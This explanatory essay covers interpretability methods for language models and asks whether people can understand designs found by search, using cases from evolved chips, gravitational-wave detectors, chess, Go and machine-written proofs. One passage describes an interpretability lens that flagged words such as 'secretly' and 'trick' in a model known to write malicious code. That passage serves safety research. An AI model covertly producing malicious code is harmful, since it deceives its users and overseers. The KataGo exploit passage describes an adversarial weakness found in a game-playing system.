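Multiplying any activation by J(ℓ), then converting the result to words the way the model's last step does, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in any one sentence.

One example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

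Across 50 of these two-step prompts, a swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance. Swaps failed most often where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

About 25 of the words the lens finds are active at a typical moment, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Yet they matter a great deal for some tasks. In a further test with 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the unspoken step into a part the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the readable part later in the computation.

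Other tasks barely use these words. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the strongest lens words, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

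Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace, which in neuroscience is a common store through which the brain's specialised processes are thought to share a small amount of information. They claim a similarity of function but not of structure, because a language model has no obvious counterpart to some parts of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, questioned the team during the work. They note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the findings changed partly in response.

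The lens leaves much unexplained. Some of its lists make no sense to anyone, and it finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is nothing to find or because the lens doesn't work there. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Knowing that "spider" was an intermediate step also doesn't explain how the model got from webs to spiders.

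The lens also works only for concepts that have a name, and mostly for those whose name is a single token. "Prompt injection", a way of hijacking a model with hidden instructions, appears as two separate words. This is a modest limitation with today's models, which learned many human concepts from human writing. It would matter much more for an invention that relied on a concept nobody had named.

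### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (May 2025) that explaining a whole network part by part is the wrong goal. In their view, the field had produced little for the effort spent on it, because a large network probably can't be reduced to mechanisms that a person could grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, looking for patterns across the whole network that correlate with properties such as honesty, much as meteorologists study storms without following each molecule of air.

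Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction. In early 2025 it reported that a popular method for finding features did worse at spotting harmful requests than a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. That December the team, led by Neel Nanda, who had explained modular addition, said it was giving up full reverse engineering as its main aim. Instead, it would start from particular safety problems, measure progress on test tasks, and try the simplest method first.

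The lens provides some evidence for this approach. When Anthropic's researchers applied it to a model that they knew would write malicious code, it turned up words such as "secretly" and "trick", which were enough to show that something was wrong without a complete explanation. Finding nothing would have been much less informative. Lindsey and colleagues say there is "a very significant likelihood" that their own method would miss a computation that matters for safety. Gurnee and colleagues point out a further weakness of probes, which can pick up information that a model contains but doesn't use.

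Gao and colleagues defend the ambitious programme. They want to build a series of sparse networks as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hope that the same circuits turn up in ordinary networks of every size. The failure on long lists is a small sign that this can happen. They also suggest a narrower project, a sparse copy of a leading model that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. But they concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

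The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to do next. Part of the disagreement is over what would count as an explanation. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought people understand a physical system if they can say something about how it will behave without solving its equations. Engineers understand flowing water this way, using approximations that range from crude and simple to accurate and complicated. Ganguli proposes that understanding AI would likewise mean knowing which approximation suits which question.

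By that standard, Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right that no person will ever grasp a whole model, and it might not matter much. The bracket circuit is a short explanation of one behaviour, and it was accurate enough to predict mistakes. But nobody has shown that equally short explanations exist for the behaviours people worry about most. For now, the pragmatic side has the better case about the largest models because its methods can run on them. That advantage depends on the resources tracing takes, which might fall if machines did it.

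### Machines that do the tracing

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. To score an explanation, GPT-4 read it and then guessed how active the neuron would be on each word of some new texts. A score of 1 meant the guesses followed the real activations perfectly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

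Part of the trouble was probably superposition, since a neuron that does several unrelated jobs has no short description. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to automated tracing has been the lack of good parts to describe, and think sparse circuits could supply them.

The scoring is also limited because it measures how well an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not how well it describes what the neuron does. "Active on the names of Texan cities" could score perfectly without showing whether the neuron helps the model name a capital, helps it choose an accent, or does nothing.

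Newer systems describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences. In one design that Gurnee and colleagues discuss, one network turns the activation into text and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. A closer match between the rebuilt activation and the original indicates a better description. These descriptions can express relations that a list of single words can't, but they take more computation, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may contain claims with no basis in the activation. A close match doesn't rule this out, because two networks trained together could come to use a word as a private signal. For example, the word "harbour" could help the second network rebuild an activation that had nothing to do with harbours.

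In a stricter test, the machine would have to use its explanation to predict what would happen if a given feature in the model were suppressed or replaced, and people would then make the change and check the result. They could check thousands of such predictions without following the explanation themselves. Correct predictions would show that the explanation was reliable, at least for changes like the ones they had tried, but people wouldn't yet understand the model.

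## Devices designed by search, and how people came to explain them

Training a neural network is a kind of search. A program scores the network, adjusts its weights to improve the score, and repeats this many times. People have used similar methods to design electronic circuits, scientific instruments and radio chips, and have then tried to figure out why the devices work.

Engineers usually design a device by combining parts they already understand. Someone designing an air conditioner already knows what a compressor does and can explain why the valve is there. She also divides the machine into pieces that she can describe briefly. A search needs only a way to produce candidate designs and a way to score them, so it can work without these descriptions.

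### Why search need not produce parts with separate jobs

Suppose a shower has to deliver 10 litres of water a minute at 40 °C. A designer might fit one knob for the flow and another for the temperature. A search might instead settle on two taps, with hot water at 60 °C and cold at 10 °C. If the hot tap supplies 6 litres a minute and the cold tap 4, the temperature is

(6 × 60 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 40 °C.

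This shower gets a perfect score, but each tap changes both the flow and the temperature. Opening the hot tap by another litre a minute raises the flow to 11 litres a minute and the temperature to about 41.8 °C. The shower with separate controls delivers water at the same flow and temperature, so a search that scores only the water gives them equal scores.

Tangled arrangements also far outnumber modular ones. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and if each pair can be connected or not, there are 2¹⁹⁰ possible wiring diagrams. Fewer than one in 10³⁶ of them splits into four separate groups of five. Modular arrangements may be more common among devices that work, and people can design the score to reward modularity. But without that reward, people would be lucky to get a device they can study one module at a time.

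### A chip bred to tell two tones apart

The best-known example comes from Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that he evolved on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This kind of chip is a grid of small cells whose functions and connections software can change. Its makers intended the cells to serve as logic gates.

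The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

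Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 cells. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what these cells did and how they connected. He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output differed between the tones. The best string survived unchanged, and offspring of the better strings filled the other 49 places. Many of the offspring combined pieces of two parents, and each had two or three random changes.

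Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations required

50 × 5,000 × 5 = 1,250,000 seconds,

or about two weeks. With some time for saving data, the run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson's earlier experiments failed because he had counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold between the two logic levels, so slight improvements did not raise the score. With a score that rewarded them, the best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, and by about generation 4,100 it worked perfectly.

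To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first discarded those with no connected path to the output, which left about half. A program then picked cells at random and held their outputs constant, undoing the change whenever the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells mattered, about as many as there are neurons in the crab's stomach ganglion.

Some of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, so anyone relying on the wiring diagram would have removed them. In one case, two working connections ran across a cell, but the cell's own output was not connected to anything. Holding that output constant still made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

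The automatic test also missed some cells that mattered. Fixing any one of certain cells in one corner did too little harm for the program to detect, but fixing all of them together did noticeable harm. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

Thompson's circuit depended on the conditions in which he had bred it. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range that had occurred during breeding, but it began to make errors when a light bulb beside the chip or open laboratory windows took the temperature outside that range. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of breeding restored perfect performance there.

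### How far the analysis got

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They first drew it as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, and found that it had three sections. Whenever the input was high, the first two sections stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds, and the third, which produced the output, held steady. The output changed only after the input fell, and settled on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds.

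The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and for 50 in each cycle of the fast one. Strangely, the circuit responded correctly to this difference even though nothing seemed to happen inside it while the input was high.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity by measuring the chip's power consumption, bringing internal signals out to its pins, and building a detector for extremely short pulses, but they found none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart, so the original circuit must have depended on some physical property of its chip.

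Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the breeding records. In the first ancestor that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The first section of the final circuit did something similar, and the other two sections turned the difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay beside the paths of these signals, where they seemed to affect the timing. Altering the delays in their simulation had an effect similar to interfering with those cells.

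The researchers never found out what stored the length of the pulse. After ruling out several other explanations, including heating, they guessed that a stray electric charge slowly built up or drained away while the input was high.

Even this partial explanation was useful. A circuit with loops can work for months and then suddenly change its behaviour, and no short test would reveal the danger. Thompson and Layzell could say this was highly unlikely here, because every high half-cycle returned the whole circuit to the same stable state. But the circuit worked less well on another chip of the same type, and they probably couldn't have predicted how much worse without understanding the part they couldn't explain.

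Other evolved circuits were hard to explain too. Layzell and Jon Bird tried to evolve oscillators, and one of the resulting circuits was really a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found that even the circuits that met the experiment's rules were often hard to analyze afterwards.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

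Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because it used properties of the chip that nobody had modelled. A search inside a simulator avoids this problem because the simulator contains only physics that people have written down. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari ran such a search for *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025.

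The existing LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light up and down two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the light that comes out. Physicists have improved the layout over decades by adding mirrors in carefully chosen places. Even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts.

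Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of beam splitters, each enclosed by mirrors. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through is effectively absent, so a program can change one layout into another by gradually adjusting how transparent the mirrors are. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings, and a five-by-five grid up to 463.

The program, Urania, began with thousands of mostly random settings. It ran 1,000 optimisations at a time, each making small changes that improved the sensitivity. Better designs replaced worse ones, while other processes removed parts that had no effect. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor.

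Here too, the score had to be designed carefully. Urania calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies across the range of interest. When the researchers used fewer, it produced useless detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies being checked. The score also did not account at first for heat in the mirror coatings, which would have made some of the simplified designs far too noisy. The researchers had to optimise those designs again with the mirrors further apart.

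Urania found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even after the researchers had optimised Voyager's settings for the same purpose. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Such a detector could detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Rana Adhikari's group, puts the increase in volume at about 50 times. For supernovae, the average gain in sensitivity was a factor of 1.6.

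These figures come from simulations that left out several sources of noise, such as the vibration of the mirrors' suspensions and the systems that keep the mirrors aligned. Caltech Experimental Gravity concedes that including this noise might change which designs are best. Adhikari made a smaller claim about the existing detectors in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He said LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if people had known the program's tricks when they built it.

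### Months of explanation

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". He said that if his students had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous. His team took months to understand what the program had done.

They first simplified the design. A program set each mirror to its maximum or minimum transparency and kept the change if the sensitivity barely fell, much as Thompson had fixed the outputs of his cells. The researchers then simplified the design further by hand, for instance by replacing a group of mirrors with a single mirror that had the same effect. After that, they could look for familiar pieces in what remained.

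One design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. Adhikari's team realised that this probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Another design, meant for detecting supernovae, bounced light between mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which the pressure of the light could move. To test how much this movement mattered, the researchers made all the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, and the signal became about a thousand times weaker. The effect was a new version of what physicists call an optical spring.

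These are good causal explanations, but the researchers found them by recognising ideas that physicists already had, much as Nanda's team recognised trigonometry in a network that added numbers. The researchers spent those months finding the right idea in a strange setting. Nobody knows how long they would have needed if the idea had been new to physics.

Krenn and colleagues explained three of the designs in detail. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks in the collection are still "completely alien" to the researchers. They have published all the designs so that others can study them.

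Simplifying a device so that people can understand it may also make it much worse. In the design for neutron-star mergers, the researchers gave up half the sensitivity to get a layout they could explain. If the average gain fell from 4.1 to about 2.05, the gain in volume would fall from 69 times to less than 9.

How easily people understand a program's designs also depends heavily on how the program presents them. Mario Krenn's earlier programs designed tabletop experiments with light. According to Scientific American, he and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand designs from the first program, MELVIN, but understood those from its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. THESEUS represented each experiment as a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines, which physicists could read directly.

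A later program of the same kind, PyTheus, proposed a new way to entangle particles that had never met. Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The design turned out to use ideas from another field, the study of interference among several photons, and his team confirmed by a separate mathematical analysis that it should work. In December 2024 a group in China reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

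Search is getting faster. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. Their method took hours to find better designs than direct optimisation found in five days. The number of unexplained designs will grow unless explanation speeds up too.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

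Radio chips contain patterns of metal that filter signals and carry them between components. Engineers usually choose these patterns from a library of familiar shapes, such as spirals. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (December 2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues used deep learning to find patterns outside the library. A neural network can predict how a pattern will behave much faster than a full simulation can, so a computer can try many patterns. The researchers produced designs in minutes, both for single metal structures and for complete circuits that work over a wide range of frequencies.

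The team manufactured some of the chips, which performed better than existing designs, according to Live Science. Many of the program's other designs didn't work, and people still had to correct them. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research at Princeton, as saying of the successful structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

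A similar case shows more clearly what Sengupta might mean. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at a random pixel, simulates the circuit, and keeps the change only if performance improves. It uses no neural network and no examples of earlier chips.

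The finished patterns look like QR codes. A commercial factory has made the chips, including power amplifiers that are over 30 per cent efficient at the high frequencies used by car radar. Chenna says nobody has yet explained why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain why they are better than his own designs.

Yet nothing about these chips is hidden. The laws of electromagnetism are well known, and the simulator can calculate what any change to the pattern would do. Every step of the search is an intervention on a single pixel. Chenna and Hashemi could have the results of thousands of these interventions and still not know why this pattern works when most would not.

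More tracing of the same kind might not help. Chenna says a single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts, as many as 1,076 pixels would allow if each could be either metal or empty. Computers could probably test every pair of these pixels, but someone would still have to find a pattern in the enormous table of results. There may be no short explanation if the performance comes from hundreds of small effects that happen to add up. But Chenna and Hashemi say only that they can't explain the designs at this time, and engineers with a working chip have little reason to spend years finding out why it works.

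Engineers can also keep the unexplained part of a device small. Zhou (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, used deep learning to design part of a Doherty amplifier, a 1930s design that stays efficient when the signal is weak. The finished amplifier delivered about 25 watts, with a peak efficiency of 51 to 63 per cent across its frequency range. Engineers know why a Doherty amplifier works, so they can treat a strange metal pattern inside one as a single module and measure what it does.

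### What the cases have in common

None of these designers was a superintelligence, and each worked on a narrow task. People chose the parts, decided how designs were scored and knew what each device was for, which made the devices easier to explain. A superintelligence might use physics that no simulator includes, as Thompson's chip did by accident, or ideas that nobody has yet published. The successes therefore show that people can explain some devices they couldn't have thought of, but are weak evidence of how often people could explain a superintelligence's inventions.

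A device's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to explain. People only partly explained a chip with 32 working cells, but physicists explained three detectors that were kilometres long. It mattered more whether people could simulate the device accurately, simplify it without ruining it, and recognise in it an idea they already knew.

| Device | Designer | Size | Effort to explain it | Understanding reached | Left over |
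|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | Artificial evolution on a real chip | 32 working cells out of 100 | Two studies, using many kinds of test | Which cells matter, and how the later sections produce the output | What stores the length of a pulse |
| Detectors found by Krenn and colleagues | Urania, a search in simulation | Up to 463 settings before simplification | Months, with help from automatic simplification | Causal explanations of three designs | Many tricks in the other designs, and performance outside the simulator |
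| PyTheus's entanglement experiment | A search over graphs | A tabletop experiment | A separate mathematical analysis | Why it works, confirmed when others built it | Nothing major reported |
| Chips by Karahan and colleagues | Deep learning | Metal structures and complete circuits | Unknown | Prediction and measurement | Why the shapes work |
| Chips by Chenna and Hashemi | Random changes to pixels, tested in simulation | About 10³²⁴ possible layouts for one component | Unknown | Prediction, and the effects of single changes | Why the shapes beat familiar ones |

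## What people learn from superhuman play and machine-written proofs

Chess endings and mathematical proofs are in some ways easier to study than a radio chip, because physical surroundings don't affect who can win a chess position or whether a proof is valid. Even so, people often can't explain why a move wins or why a theorem is true.

### Perfect play from a table

An endgame table records, for every possible position of a few chess pieces, whether White can force a win and in how many moves. To make a table, a computer first marks the positions where Black is checkmated, then works backwards. If White can move into a marked position, White wins in one move. If every legal move for Black leads to a position that White wins, Black's current position is also a win for White. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins.

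This procedure uses no chess ideas, such as a fork or a trapped king. In the 1980s the AI researcher Donald Michie and his colleagues wanted to know whether people could still learn such ideas from a table made this way. They chose the ending of two bishops against a knight, for which Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed a table of about 121 million positions. The table had already proved the chess books wrong by showing that the bishops win even against a famous defensive formation.

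John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, studied the ending at length with the table's help. He divided a sample win into five phases, and his magazine published detailed descriptions of how to win. He could not handle every position in a later test, but Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) credited him with "at least partial mastery" in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*.

The team then tried a harder ending, a queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the team not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, though they may have had other reasons for not replying.

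Michie's team also hoped that a program could find the concepts itself and teach them to people. By the end of 1988 they had tried this only on a much easier problem, working out when a position with two kings and a rook is illegal. CIGOL, a program by their colleague Stephen Muggleton, was given two illegal positions, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with them on c5 and d6. It proposed a new relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, and labelled it "p39". When it prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

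CIGOL had picked out a variable that nobody had given it, the step that the 11th-century investigators of the air conditioner would have been unable to take. But the user could name the variable, p39, only because it was already familiar. If p39 had taken a page to state and matched nothing in any chess book, the user might not have known whether to keep it.

### Whether table moves have explanations

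David Manheim, who works on AI risk, and the essayist Gwern Branwen have disagreed about what endgame tables imply for superintelligence. Manheim started from the idea that superhuman chess is still chess, so people can replay a strong program's games and mostly see what it is doing. Gwern replied that endgame tables are an exception. He thinks people who believe they understand a table's forced mate in 50 are largely fooling themselves. In his view, the moves win because of how millions of continuations turn out, and asking for a reason is like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is.

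Manheim replied that an endgame table comes from exhaustive search, not from greater intelligence. There are far too many possible viruses or tiny machines for an inventor to try them all, so it would need something more like good intuition about where to look. If such intuitions are common, a superintelligence could make things that people can't understand. But if good designs are as patternless as endgame moves, a superintelligence couldn't find them either.

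Some sets of possibilities are indeed too large to search exhaustively. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10⁶⁰, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years. But even a partial search can produce something people can't explain. Chenna and Hashemi's program tried only a minute fraction of the possible metal patterns, yet they can't explain its chips. Many inventions could be like these chips, found partly by skill and partly by trial and error.

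Gwern's claim also seems too strong for the ending Roycroft studied, since a person who partly masters an ending has found some regularity in it. Some of the remaining moves may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no explanation of them is shorter than the full list of continuations. The table doesn't show which ones, because its entries would be the same whether or not anyone could explain them.

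### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, too many to store in a table, so AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to explore the sequences of moves that could follow. Whatever the network has learned must be far more compact than a list of positions, so people might be able to learn some of it too.

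Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to be difficult. In each, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that it had considered. Let z⁺ be the list of the network's activations at some point in the chosen line, and z⁻ the list at the same point in a weaker one. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

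v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. (For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.) Many lists of weights could satisfy this, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. Each such list was a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts fit only a single position or represented something players already knew. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. It trained on positions that illustrated the concept and was then tested on new ones. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 per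 cent of the candidates.

A second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than activations from human games. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that passed the first. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

Four grandmasters then took part, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these scores:

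| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that people can learn such concepts.

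The players' comments are perhaps better evidence than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to that square. This matters because in one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the black pawn has advanced but lost if it is still on its starting square. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster could explain what the advanced pawn changed, and causal understanding requires this kind of what-if knowledge. On four new puzzles for the same concept, this player found two of the moves, after finding none in the first four.

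Another concept involved preferring space and active pieces to extra material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes but then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

Most of these ideas combined things chess players already think about, such as space, king safety and the value of pieces, but AlphaZero weighted them differently. The ideas were therefore closer to the optical spring that physicists recognised in a strange detector than to an entirely new concept, such as pressure would have been in the 11th century. The filters also selected concepts that a learner could pick up from a few examples. Nobody knows how many of the rejected concepts were noise and how many were good ideas that are hard to teach.

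### Go after AlphaGo

Many more people have learned from machines in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. The journal version of the chess study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treats this move as a leading example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

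*Computers and chess masters* reviews work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human players' decisions was roughly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. Their measure of quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

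Shin and colleagues found that players serving in the South Korean army, who couldn't use the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This natural experiment makes it likely that the programs, rather than something else, caused the improvement.

It is less clear whether players understood what they had learned. Since 2017 human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests people may be copying the programs. Someone can memorise an opening without knowing why it is good. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a remarkable increase in new opening ideas between 2018 and 2021, and Shin and colleagues linked novelty with better decisions. Players who only copied would have trouble once an opponent left the memorised line, so some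 of the improvement probably reflects understanding.

People have still not caught up with Go programs. No human has had a Go rating above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player 1,285 points behind would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Yet people can understand and exploit a weakness in a superhuman player. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while playing elsewhere to draw its replies away, and KataGo did not respond to the threat. Another program had found this weakness by playing more than a million games against KataGo, but Pelrine learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

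### A proof too long to survey

Go players can find out whether a move worked without understanding it, because the game ends with a winner. Mathematicians traditionally learn that a theorem is true by following its proof. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem challenged this. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours.

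The proof is by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, we could pick one with the fewest countries. This map couldn't contain a country with exactly three neighbours, because we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours had. Arrangements of countries ruled out by similar reasoning are called reducible. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken compiled a list of well over a thousand reducible arrangements and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them, so no such map exists.

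The case of three neighbours takes a few lines. Many other cases required a computer to work through huge numbers of colourings. This took more than a thousand hours in all, and nobody could check the work by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof like Appel and Haken's gives mathematical knowledge. He held that proofs have to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and see that it is right. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's proof. He argued that if mathematicians accept the theorem, they must therefore change their idea of proof and admit that some mathematics rests on a kind of experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is only how people check proofs, not part of what makes something a proof.

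Teller seems right about knowing that a theorem is true. Surveying a proof isn't especially reliable. Alfred Kempe published a short, surveyable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood didn't show that it was wrong until eleven years later. And in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the computer proof in which another program checked every step.

But Tymoczko's worry still applies to explanation. Although mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof and its easy cases, they don't have a short reason why all the hard cases are reducible, which leaves them in much the same position as Roycroft with his bishops.

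### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, now the best-known proof checker, checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against a small set of logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, barring a fault in Lean. This holds regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. For example, mathematicians have been trying since the 18th century to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly covered only even numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no such numbers exist. People therefore have to read the statement and definitions carefully, although these are usually far shorter than the proof.

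A formal proof also makes it very easy to trace which steps depend on an assumption. Anyone can delete the assumption and run the check again, and the steps that fail are the ones that depended on it. This is as precise an intervention as changing one weight in a neural network. But it shows only that this proof needs the assumption, since a different proof might not. A reader can also have a complete record of which steps depend on which others and still have no idea why anyone would try them.

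### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and it carries a million-dollar prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more.

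Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medalist, found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but said "the paper is not written for humans".

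Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code still contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but people who read the paper to understand the result have been studying an argument that Lean never checked.

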